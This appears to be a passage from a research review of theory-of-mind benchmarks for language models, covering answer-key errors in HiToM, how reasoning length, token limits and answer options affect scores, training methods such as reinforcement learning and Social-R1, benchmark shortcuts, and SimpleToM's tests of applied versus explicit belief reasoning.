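A fourth-order question also takes less reasoning than its wording suggests. Suppose four people watch someone move a cake, and each knows the others are watching. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" then has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) measures this with "effective order", the number of different events a solver needs to work out each layer of belief in turn. HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an average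 effective order of 2.07, and only 3 reach four. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a less nested question.

The same audit found errors in HiToM's answer key. The dataset stores each question twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. For 138 of the 600 questions, including 55 of the 120 at the fourth order, the key gives the two copies different answers. Gong and colleagues appear to have used both copies, because their counts of correct answers imply 240 questions per order. If so, a model that gave the same answer to both copies could score at most 77% at the fourth order. The errors lower the scores of all nine models, but they do not explain why some fell so much further than others.

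### Changing how long a model reasons

On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and its correct ones are much shorter. The long, wrong responses come mostly from higher-order questions. The pattern is weaker on ToMATO and weakest on ToMBench. This pattern alone does not show that length causes errors, because a hard question can lead to both a long response and a wrong answer. Gong and colleagues therefore changed the amount of reasoning directly in three ways.

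OpenAI's models were tested at different reasoning effort settings. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort and 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference.

A year earlier, Kim and colleagues had varied reasoning effort in o1 and o3-mini and found that more effort did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. On MMToM-QA, o3-mini rose from 55.0% at low effort to 71.5% at high effort. On ParaphrasedToMi, it averaged 64.0% at both settings. At low effort it scored about the same on false-belief questions (62.5%) and true-belief questions (65.5%), but at high effort it leaned towards false-belief answers, getting nearly every false-belief question right and most true-belief questions wrong.

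For open models, Gong and colleagues limited the length of the reasoning. When a trace reached the limit, they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, forcing it to answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% in its normal thinking mode and 55.8% with thinking off. On ToMATO, a limit of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score from 71.4% to 72.8%. The best limit varied with the model and the test, and they picked it after seeing the scores, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would with a limit chosen in advance.

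No single limit suited every case, so they also developed Slow-to-Fast, a method that sets the stopping point during the reasoning. Reasoning models often write "wait" before rechecking a step or trying another approach. Slow-to-Fast counts these words, and when the model is about to write a third, the program inserts a sentence telling it to choose an answer by intuition.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
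|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% → 55.7% | 64.8% → 70.0% | 72.9% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% → 68.2% | 71.4% → 72.4% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3% → 39.7% | 49.0% → 50.5% | 55.9% → 56.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% → 70.1% | 70.6% → 70.8% | 77.3% → 76.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6% → 45.1% | 58.6% → 57.8% | 65.5% → 62.6% |

The R1-Distill models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On HiToM, stopping early clearly helped four of the five models. On the other two tests it mostly made little difference, except for a gain for Qwen3-8B on ToMATO and a loss for the Llama model on ToMBench. For Qwen3-8B on HiToM, Slow-to-Fast did no better than turning thinking off and much worse than a fixed limit of 1,500 tokens. Counting "wait" is evidently a rough guide to when more reasoning will stop helping.

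Thinking helps on some questions even when it hurts on others. On fourth-order HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with thinking off. A perfect selector, which picked the better mode for every question, would get 146 of 240 right, or 61%, compared with 45% for thinking alone. Gong and colleagues take this as a reason to build models that adapt their effort to the question. No such selector exists, however, and some of the disagreement between modes may come from the conflicting answer keys.

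### What chain-of-thought prompts added

Gong and colleagues also found that moderate reasoning helped models not in thinking mode. On HiToM, chain-of-thought prompting raised DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. DeepSeek-V3's responses stayed fairly short, and its score came close to o3's.

The starting points of 66.5% and 52.5% are lower than the same models' scores in the main comparison, 69.4% and 58.6%, probably because of the two copies of each HiToM question. 69.4% is the average of 66.5% and 72.3%, and 58.6% is the average of 52.5% and 64.7%, so the scores "without reasoning" seem to combine plain prompts and chain-of-thought prompts in equal parts.

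If so, the main HiToM comparison understates the benefit of reasoning. Compared with plain prompts alone, turning thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's score by 15.5 points instead of 9.4. DeepSeek-V3 still beats DeepSeek-R1 with either prompt. The size of the chain-of-thought gain is also uncertain, because the two copies' answer keys differ on 23% of the questions, so a model could give the same answers to both and score higher on one.

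### Searching the options for an answer

In the traces they read, Gong and colleagues found that some errors involved models searching the list of possible answers for one they could justify, instead of working out an answer first. They call this option matching. To test its effect, they removed the 15 options from HiToM, where the answer is always a container named in the story.

| Model | With options | Without options |
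|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Removing the options normally makes a test harder because the solver can no longer guess from a list or rule answers out, and Qwen3-8B with thinking off did score lower without them. The two reasoning models instead made large gains, which is good evidence that the list was interfering with their reasoning. It is less clear whether the options led the models to justify a wrong answer, or whether 15 candidates gave them more to check and made their responses longer.

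Answer options affect models differently. You et al. wrote new nested-belief questions and asked them both open-ended and with seven options, without requesting extended thinking. The options raised accuracy from 34.0% to 92.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 34.2% to 44.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 36.2% to 30.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy hardly changed. Since the stories and questions were identical, Claude's increase shows how much a list of options can reveal about the answer. The experiment did not test whether options mislead a model during long reasoning, but its results rule out the idea that options generally make social questions harder.

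Gong and colleagues then tried to keep the answer options but prevent the model from using them as a shortcut. Their method, Think-to-Match, hides the options until the model finishes reasoning or the "wait" counter stops it. The model then picks the option closest to its own conclusion. In one example, it traces a green pepper through a story, concludes that the pepper is in the blue suitcase, and picks "blue suitcase" once the options appear. The method improved results on HiToM.

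It did not help on ToMATO or ToMBench, where a question can have many reasonable answers. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. Without seeing the options, the model suggested that the smile might signal that they agree to go to the park. The options include remembering a joke and suggesting that they make new friends together, but none mentions the park. The model's suggestion was reasonable but did not help it choose between the options.

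In another example, the model had to explain why a manager nods to an employee. It interpreted the nod as a sign of support, then made up four answer options that the question might include. On questions like these, reading the options first may be part of understanding the question, and a person taking the test would probably do the same. Option matching is therefore a clearer fault on HiToM, where the story determines the answer, than on ToMBench, where the solver has to choose the best of four interpretations.

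### Unfinished answers

Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens where a model's settings allowed it. English text usually has four to five characters per token, so a response that reaches this limit is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster in this range. Many of them may be responses that reached the limit before giving an answer, which would count as wrong whatever the answer would have been. This is an inference, because the paper does not report how many responses reached the limit.

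Responses cut off by token limits are a well-known problem in other areas. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, warns that researchers often copy a token limit from models that do not reason and mistake unfinished responses for a lack of ability. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that thinking lowered Qwen3's scores on three of six datasets, mostly because responses reached the token limit.

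Two mathematics studies show that harder problems need a higher output limit. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same limit with thinking on and off. With a limit of 256 tokens on grade-school problems, the model scored 18.0% with thinking and 87.5% without. In the thinking mode, 98.6% of responses hit the limit, and the few that finished were all correct. At 2,048 tokens, the two modes were equally accurate. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used harder problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9% when the limit dropped from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048, and 93.3% of responses were cut short.

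Several details in the HiToM results fit this explanation, starting with how low the worst scores are. On third- and fourth-order questions, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Qwen3-8B with thinking all scored below the one in three that a model would get by guessing among the containers in HiToM's sample stories. A model that gives no answer scores zero, but one that lost track of the nested beliefs should still do better than these models did, because the object's real location or the answer to a simpler question is often correct.

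To estimate how many responses would have to be cut off to explain the gap, let *u* be the share that never reach an answer and *a* the accuracy of the rest. The score is then (1 − *u*) × *a*. For DeepSeek-R1's finished responses to be as accurate as DeepSeek-V3's, *u* would have to be 68% on fourth-order questions and 21% across all of HiToM. Both figures are plausible given the results in mathematics, but there is no evidence that the finished responses were that accurate.

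In the token-limit experiment, the best reasoning limit for Qwen3-32B on HiToM was 2,000 tokens, only 48 below the default limit on the whole response. Such a small cut is very unlikely to have made the reasoning more moderate, but it did guarantee an answer. Slow-to-Fast also guarantees an answer whenever it intervenes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) found that ending a model's thinking after 512 tokens and leaving room for the answer produced far fewer unfinished responses than limiting the whole response to 512 tokens, although it also gave the model more tokens in total.

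Unfinished answers could therefore explain much of the link between length and error, the low scores at higher orders, and the benefit of stopping early. They could also explain part of the gain from removing the answer options, if models then spent fewer tokens checking them. They may explain o3's decline at high effort, but only if the limit covered its hidden reasoning, which the paper does not specify.

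They do not explain why Qwen3-8B with thinking off got worse without answer options, or why Think-to-Match failed on open-ended questions. Nor do they explain Kim and colleagues' results for o3-mini, where false-belief accuracy rose as true-belief accuracy fell, since a model that ran out of tokens would do worse on both.

Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Gong and colleagues call the default runs unconstrained when they describe the token-limit experiment, so the 2,048-token limit may not have applied to those runs. They also read reasoning that led to wrong predictions and sorted the mistakes into five kinds: citing things the story does not contain, losing track of events, answering from the wrong person's perspective, treating a claim as a fact, and inventing a cause. None of the five is an unfinished answer, but they do not say how common each kind was, so unfinished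 responses could still be numerous.

A higher limit would not fix every response. *SEER* (2025) found that, of the responses to coding problems that hit a limit of 16,384 tokens, 86.4% were repeating themselves in a loop. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that accuracy still declined at long lengths. If DeepSeek-R1 was also looping on HiToM, its long responses were a failure of reasoning, and the limit only determined when they stopped.

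The best test would be to rerun the same models on HiToM with a much higher limit and count the unfinished responses. Newer studies offer less direct evidence, most of which favours more reasoning. You et al. wrote fourth-order questions that do require four separate events, and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average accuracy was 20.0% with direct answers, 39.3% with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.5% with extended thinking. The comparison is not exact because the direct score covers dialogues as well as stories, but the gain is large and comes at the order where DeepSeek-R1 did worst. *Sanzaru* (2026) varied the thinking budget of Qwen-3.8-Flash in a cooperative game whose players have different information. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with a 4,096-token limit and 59.7% with no limit.

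### Fast intuition and slow deliberation

Gong and colleagues relate their results to dual-process theory, a theory in psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). On this view, ordinary models resemble System 1 and reasoning models resemble System 2. Slow thinking helps in mathematics because a model can check each step. Social questions offer fewer checks, so a model that keeps reasoning may abandon a correct first answer. Gong and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model, for example by having a fast one propose an answer and a slow one verify it.

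Their results fit this explanation poorly. HiToM is the closest of the three tests to a logic puzzle because its answers follow from fixed rules, yet long reasoning lowered accuracy most on it. ToMBench, which includes hints and tactless remarks, gives a model much less to check, but reasoning models scored higher in every pairing on that test.

Long responses can also signal failure on non-social questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% for fairly short responses and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy barely declined. The paper interprets DeepSeek-R1's very long responses as a sign that the model is struggling. On theory-of-mind tests, Kim and colleagues found that responses with wrong answers were longer than those with correct answers on ParaphrasedToMi,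 but about as long or shorter on MMToM-QA.

Length can still have an effect of its own. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights fixed and varied only how long it thought, up to 8,192 tokens. They gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. People usually infer this, although "some" is logically compatible with "all". Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B made this inference 37.2 points more often after 128 tokens of thinking and 21.8 points less often after 1,024. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at different stages and forced an answer, models tended to choose the everyday reading early on and the literal one later.

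This resembles the loss of a good first impression that Gong and colleagues describe. Difficult questions cannot explain it, because the comparison uses the same sentences throughout. It does not show that thinking harms social understanding in general. The literal reading of "some" is not strictly a mistake, and longer thinking raised the same model's accuracy on figurative language by 10.7 points. The effect also depends on the model. Kou and colleagues found a shift towards literal readings of "some" or "or" in 30 of 40 open models, but DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally when allowed to think.

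## What training on social reasoning teaches

The experiments described so far varied how much an already trained model wrote before answering. Developers can also train a model on social questions, which usually raises its scores a great deal. The model may have become better at working out who believes what, or it may have learned patterns in the test's stories and answers.

### Five small models and one reward

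Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Four have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B), and the fifth, 7B-1M, is a 7B model that accepts much longer inputs. The training set had 3,200 questions. HiToM's story generator supplied 2,000, from order zero to three, and the rest came from ExploreToM, a benchmark whose program searches for plots that are hard for models. Lu and colleagues kept all fourth-order questions for testing.

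They trained each model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a question with its correct answer and adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely. It never practises writing reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a program gives it a reward with two parts:

- Format earns +1 if the reasoning and the answer are each inside the required markers, and −1 otherwise.
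- The answer earns +2 if it is correct and the format is right, and −2 otherwise.

A correct, well-formatted response earned a reward of 3, a wrong but well-formatted one earned −1, and a badly formatted one earned −3. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent before training, after reinforcement learning, and after supervised fine-tuning. The last column uses ExploreToM stories that a language model rewrote as fuller prose.

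| Model | HiToM | New fourth-order questions | ToMi | ExploreToM | ExploreToM, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3 / 70.8 / 81.0 | 23.8 / 85.8 / 88.2 | 29.4 / 54.3 / 77.8 | 60.5 / 93.3 / 89.7 | 55.0 / 72.6 / 69.9 |
| 1.5B | 40.7 / 79.2 / 80.5 | 25.2 / 89.3 / 86.2 | 54.1 / 75.9 / 76.3 | 54.8 / 90.1 / 93.5 | 43.5 / 70.7 / 74.7 |
| 3B | 39.2 / 81.2 / 87.0 | 27.5 / 88.2 / 92.7 | 47.8 / 80.2 / 79.6 | 47.4 / 93.4 / 95.8 | 49.8 / 78.1 / 75.0 |
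| 7B | 52.2 / 83.3 / 87.3 | 28.8 / 82.8 / 94.0 | 54.7 / 74.0 / 80.9 | 59.4 / 91.7 / 96.0 | 45.4 / 74.8 / 78.0 |
| 7B-1M | 40.7 / 84.5 / 86.5 | 17.8 / 94.5 / 93.7 | 54.9 / 81.1 / 81.1 | 37.3 / 92.3 / 95.1 | 41.5 / 77.2 / 75.6 |

Both kinds of training produced large gains at every model size. Supervised fine-tuning scored higher in 18 of the 25 comparisons, although it trained the models only to give answers. After either kind of training, even the 0.5B model did far better on fourth-order questions than GPT-4o, which scored 46.2%.

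### Shorter reasoning, higher scores

After reinforcement learning, the 7B model's responses stayed about as long as before, but the models with 3B parameters or fewer wrote much shorter ones, which Lu and colleagues call reasoning collapse. The 1.5B model's responses shrank by 88.4% while its HiToM score almost doubled.

One fourth-order story shows what was left. Five people are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, and then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves, and William puts it back in the red envelope. Later, Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the bathtub. Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is? The answer is the red envelope, because Ella left before anyone moved the tomato and Gracie does not know about the private message.

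After reinforcement learning, the 7B-1M model went through the exits and moves in order, noted that the message was private, and answered correctly. The 3B model also answered correctly, but its three sentences left Benjamin out of the final chain of beliefs and misstated where he last saw the tomato. The 1.5B model wrote one sentence, which gave the wrong answer. The 0.5B model copied the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions instead of reasoning, then gave the right answer, a response that earns the full reward of 3.

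Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the reasoning of some models for coherence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 7B-1M model's rating rose from 0.515 to 0.717, close to GPT-4o's 0.727. The 3B model's reasoning became shorter, but its rating also rose, from 0.423 to 0.598. "Collapse" better describes the 0.5B and 1.5B models, but they have no published ratings. GPT-4.1 saw the correct answer while rating, so it may have favoured reasoning that reached that answer.

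### What the written steps contributed

These results show that a model can pass such benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's mind. The fine-tuned models wrote no reasoning steps, and the 0.5B model's placeholder text contained no information about the story. The scores don't show whether the models still tracked beliefs internally or used a simpler rule that happens to give the same answers.

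Even if the larger models can answer correctly without their reasoning traces, the traces contain useful information. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the trained 7B-1M model's reasoning along with each fourth-order question, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. With the reasoning's concluding sentence removed, accuracy was still 77.3%. The 3B model's reasoning raised it to 76.2%, or 55.8% without the conclusion.

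However, a trace can still contain the answer after its conclusion is removed. In the tomato example, the 7B-1M model had already written that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope, so GPT-4o-mini could have copied the location from there. These results also do not show that the traces are faithful, because Lu and colleagues do not report whether editing a step, such as when Ella left, changes the model's answer.

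The two training methods also affected performance on grade-school mathematics differently. Reinforcement learning barely changed the 7B-1M model's accuracy, which fell from 91.1% to 90.8%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced scores to nearly zero, perhaps because the models had learned to answer immediately.

### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B similar training. The table shows a strange pattern in the model's HiToM accuracy after training on different belief orders.

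| Trained on | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Order 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Order 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

After training on first-, second- and third-order belief questions, the model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Training only on fourth-order questions nearly halved its accuracy on first-order ones. These results suggest that the model had not learned to reason about nested beliefs, because a model that had should find one layer easier than four.

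HiToM's structure probably explains this. Its characters leave one by one, so the last location that all the characters in a question saw is usually where the object was when the first of them left. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters. If the generator picks them at random, the first person to leave the room is among them four times out of five. In a simple story without messages, a model could therefore get at least 80% of fourth-order questions right by always naming the object's location at the first exit, without reading the names in the question. A first-order question names only one character, who would be the first to leave only one time in five. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that a similar rule, based on a single character's exit, correctly answers 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

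The gains also did not carry over to different material. Sarangi and Salam trained seven models on combinations of HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, then tested them on OpenToM, which has longer stories and includes questions about how full or accessible a container is. The untrained model scored 59.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, and the trained ones scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training on FANToM's two-choice questions raised accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%, but accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.9% on questions about the same kind of conversation that required a list of everyone who knew something.

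Lu and colleagues tested their models on puzzles similar to the training data. The fourth-order questions came from the same generator as the training stories, the rewritten ExploreToM stories kept the original plots, and ToMi also consists of short stories about moved objects. The results show that the models learned more than individual answers, but they do not establish that this learning is useful outside this family of puzzles, even though Lu and colleagues described the models' abilities as generalisable.

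### Rewarding the reasoning itself

If rewarding correct answers lets reasoning deteriorate, an obvious remedy is to reward the reasoning too. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Social-R1* with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions, called ToMBench-Hard, and used 700 for training and 100 for testing. The questions cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal remarks.

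The method follows a psychological account of how people handle social situations, in four stages: notice the relevant cues, interpret them, work out people's goals, and choose a response. Several rewards depend on how the model gets to its answer:

- Structure: GPT-4o judges whether the reasoning goes through the four stages in order.
- Content: a separate model scores whether each stage is supported by the story and gets the characters' mental states right.
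- Length: a formula penalises repetition and reasoning that is too short or too long.

The total reward is *F* × [2*A* + τ*w*(*S* + *C*)] × *L*, where *F* stands for correct format, *A* for a correct answer, *S* for structure, *C* for content and *L* for length. The factor τ scales the reasoning rewards, and *w* grows during training, so the model first learns to answer correctly and is later rewarded more for reasoning well. Because *L* multiplies everything else, a correct but rambling response gets a lower reward.

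To train the content scorer, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write reference reasoning for each question and had GPT-5 compare the models' reasoning with it. The resulting scorer agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs of responses.

The table compares each model before training, after training with only the answer and format rewards, and after training with all the rewards.

| Benchmark | 4B: before | 4B: answer reward | 4B: all rewards | 8B: before | 8B: answer reward | 8B: all rewards |
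|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 63.6% | 59.3% | 65.7% | 61.8% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| ToMBench-Hard | 34.0% | 39.5% | 48.5% | 39.8% | 50.4% | 62.8% |
| SocialIQa | 74.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| SimpleToM | 54.1% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| EmoBench | 53.1% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| MotiveBench | 84.4% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 68.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
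| HiToM | 56.2% | 52.8% | 65.8% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |
| TactfulToM | 45.8% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Average | 58.2% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 73.1% |

Wu and colleagues give the last average as 72.7%, but the eight scores work out to 73.1%. Either way, o3 remained ahead at 74.5%.

For the 8B model, the answer reward alone produced about four fifths of the average gain. Rewarding the reasoning as well added about three points, mostly on ToMBench-Hard and HiToM, and made little difference on SocialIQa, EmoBench or ToMBench. For the 4B model, the reasoning rewards accounted for about half of the gain, and with only the answer reward, the model got worse on four of the eight tests. Rewarding the reasoning seems to help small models most, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that small models stop reasoning when only the answer is rewarded.

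Wu and colleagues also removed one reward at a time. Without the length reward, the 8B model's reasoning became about 250% longer and its HiToM score fell from 70.8% to 62.7%. The results for the other rewards are less certain because some numbers appear to be copying errors. For example, the 4B and 8B models trained without the structure reward have identical ToMBench scores in all six categories.

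The rewards changed how the models reasoned. The 8B model trained only on answers often mentioned the answer options more than five times in the opening stage of its reasoning, which is a sign of option matching. The fully trained model hardly mentioned them until the end. In a human review of 80 responses, removing the content reward lowered the share with a correct interpretation of the cues from 77.5% to 71.3%, a difference of only five responses.

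Reasoning rewards also depend on the answer key. In one ToMBench-Hard question, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums and historic districts. The question is where Isabella invites Ethan to go on a trip. The answer key lists a museum tour, although the story includes nothing about Ethan's tastes. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek. The trained 8B model chose the museum, on the reasoning that Isabella would seek a compromise.

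In a similar question, a lawyer invites a painter to an event, and the official answer, an art gallery, is sensible. A model that had learned to pick "the other person's" preference would get both questions right. The content reward would not correct this, because o3 had the official answer before it wrote its reference reasoning.

### Errors and wording in the tests

Faulty questions are common in older benchmarks too. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026) reviewed three social-reasoning tests by hand. They found faults in 576 of the 1,954 questions (29.5%) in SocialIQa, a multiple-choice test of everyday social situations. Some were duplicates or had broken grammar, while others had several equally good answers or only implausible ones. The answer key was wrong for 50 of the 600 ToMi questions they sampled. Four of the 44 stories about tactless remarks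 that make up FauxPas-EAI also had problems.

Mousavi and colleagues then removed the faulty SocialIQa questions and tested the same models again.

| Model | All SocialIQa questions | Sound questions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% |
| o1-preview | 80% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% |

The same models scored 7 to 12 points higher after the questions were removed, a gain as large as some training methods produce. The top two models also switched places. These figures imply that o1-preview answered only about 51% of the removed questions correctly. Part of the increase may come from the review method, because reviewers used surprising model answers to help find faulty questions.

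Question wording and scoring rules also affect results. When GPT-4o rephrased each sound SocialIQa question in five ways, every model's score shifted noticeably. The reviewers checked only 15% of the rephrasings by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning. On ToMi, about 30% of the responses scored as wrong were true but less specific than the key, such as naming the room instead of the container. Training can correct this just by teaching a model which kind of answer the test expects, which may have inflated some of Lu and colleagues' gains. Before training, their 7B-1M model scored 37.3% on ExploreToM and the much smaller 0.5B model scored 60.5%, which is hard to explain by reasoning ability alone.

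### What a test must contain

To credit a gain to reasoning, researchers need a test with a checked answer key, scoring that accepts equivalent answers, and more than one wording of each question. They also need to measure how well simple rules score. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that three rules answer 91% of ExploreToM questions without tracking any beliefs. One rule is to name the only room the story mentions. Lu and colleagues' trained models scored 90% to 96%, so most of that performance needs no theory of mind.

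The same paper tested eight benchmarks for such rules and kept four that it calls shortcut-free, including OpenToM and ToMATO. It counted a rule only if it beat guessing by at least 20 points, so weaker shortcuts may remain. For example, the word-overlap baseline that Shinoda and colleagues tried on ToMATO's first-order belief questions beats guessing by 15.8 points. Papers that report gains should therefore also report the score of the best known rule.

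A comparison model must also have the same training without written reasoning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* includes this control for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 90.0% |

Writing out reasoning added 10.4 points on OpenToM and 2.9 on ToMATO. A 3B model gained more on OpenToM, from 60.1% to 83.0%, so small models can benefit from written steps when the training questions are harder to answer by following a rule. The comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is less clear, because reinforcement learning started with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) twenty times higher.

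Some test questions should come from a source the model did not train on. After training on OpenToM, the supervised model's ToMATO score fell from 67.5% to 56.8%, while the score of the model trained to reason rose to 70.4%. That gain was smaller than the one on OpenToM, but Sarangi and Salam's models showed no clear gain on unfamiliar stories.

Finally, the test should include pairs of stories in which a small change, such as replacing "likes" with "dislikes", reverses the answer. On changed OpenToM stories, accuracy was 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 81.2% after reinforcement learning with reasoning. If *a* is accuracy on the original stories and *b* is accuracy on the changed ones, at least (*a* + *b* − 1)/*a* of the originally correct answers must also be correct after the change. This minimum is 59% for the supervised model and 79% for the reasoning model.

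## Using an inferred mental state to predict, judge or act

Most false-belief questions ask a model to state what someone believes or where they will look. In daily life, people more often use such knowledge without stating it. For example, a shop assistant might realise a customer hasn't noticed a crack in a plate and point it out. Psychologists use the term "explicit theory of mind" for stating a mental state and "applied theory of mind" for using it. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and written reasoning doesn't necessarily help with both.

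### One story, three questions

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference with two-sentence stories. In one, Mary takes a can of Pringles from a supermarket shelf to the cashier, and the chips inside are mouldy.

| Question | Answer from what Mary knows | Answer from the facts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No | Yes |
| Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay | Report it |
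| She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes | No |

The story does not describe what Mary saw, so the solver has to infer that she could not see into the closed can. The second question also requires predicting what an unaware shopper would do. The third requires judging Mary by what she knew rather than by what was in the can.

The benchmark has 1,147 stories and 3,441 questions, drawn from ten everyday situations such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods, unseen cheating and locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three annotators judged valid. Every question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that answers from the facts alone gets 0%, so a score far below 50% reflects a consistent mistake rather than guessing.

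The first version of the paper dates from October 2024, and a revised version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The table separates models that existed in October 2024 from those that came out later. Sampling error is at most three points either way.

| Model | Type | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Released by October 2024** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
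| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| **Released later** | | | | |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Ordinary | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 85.4% | 66.8% | 41.3% |
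| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The gap persists in newer models. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 64.4% of the behaviour questions, so in at least 34% of the stories it recognised that the character was unaware but still predicted what an aware person would do. Its judgements were less accurate than chance.

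Reasoning models generally judged behaviour better than the large non-reasoning models, but their scores vary too much for reasoning to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's o1 scored 25 points lower on behaviour than its earlier trial version, o1-preview. GPT-4.5-preview, which is not a reasoning model, predicted behaviour about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 had the best judgement score, but without a result for DeepSeek-V3, we cannot tell how much of that came from reasoning training.

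Performance also varied with the situation in the story. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they inferred mental states, and Gu and colleagues suggest this may be due to safety training on medical topics. Several large models judged behaviour somewhat better in stories about misleading containers, which resemble classic psychology tests that the models may have seen in training.

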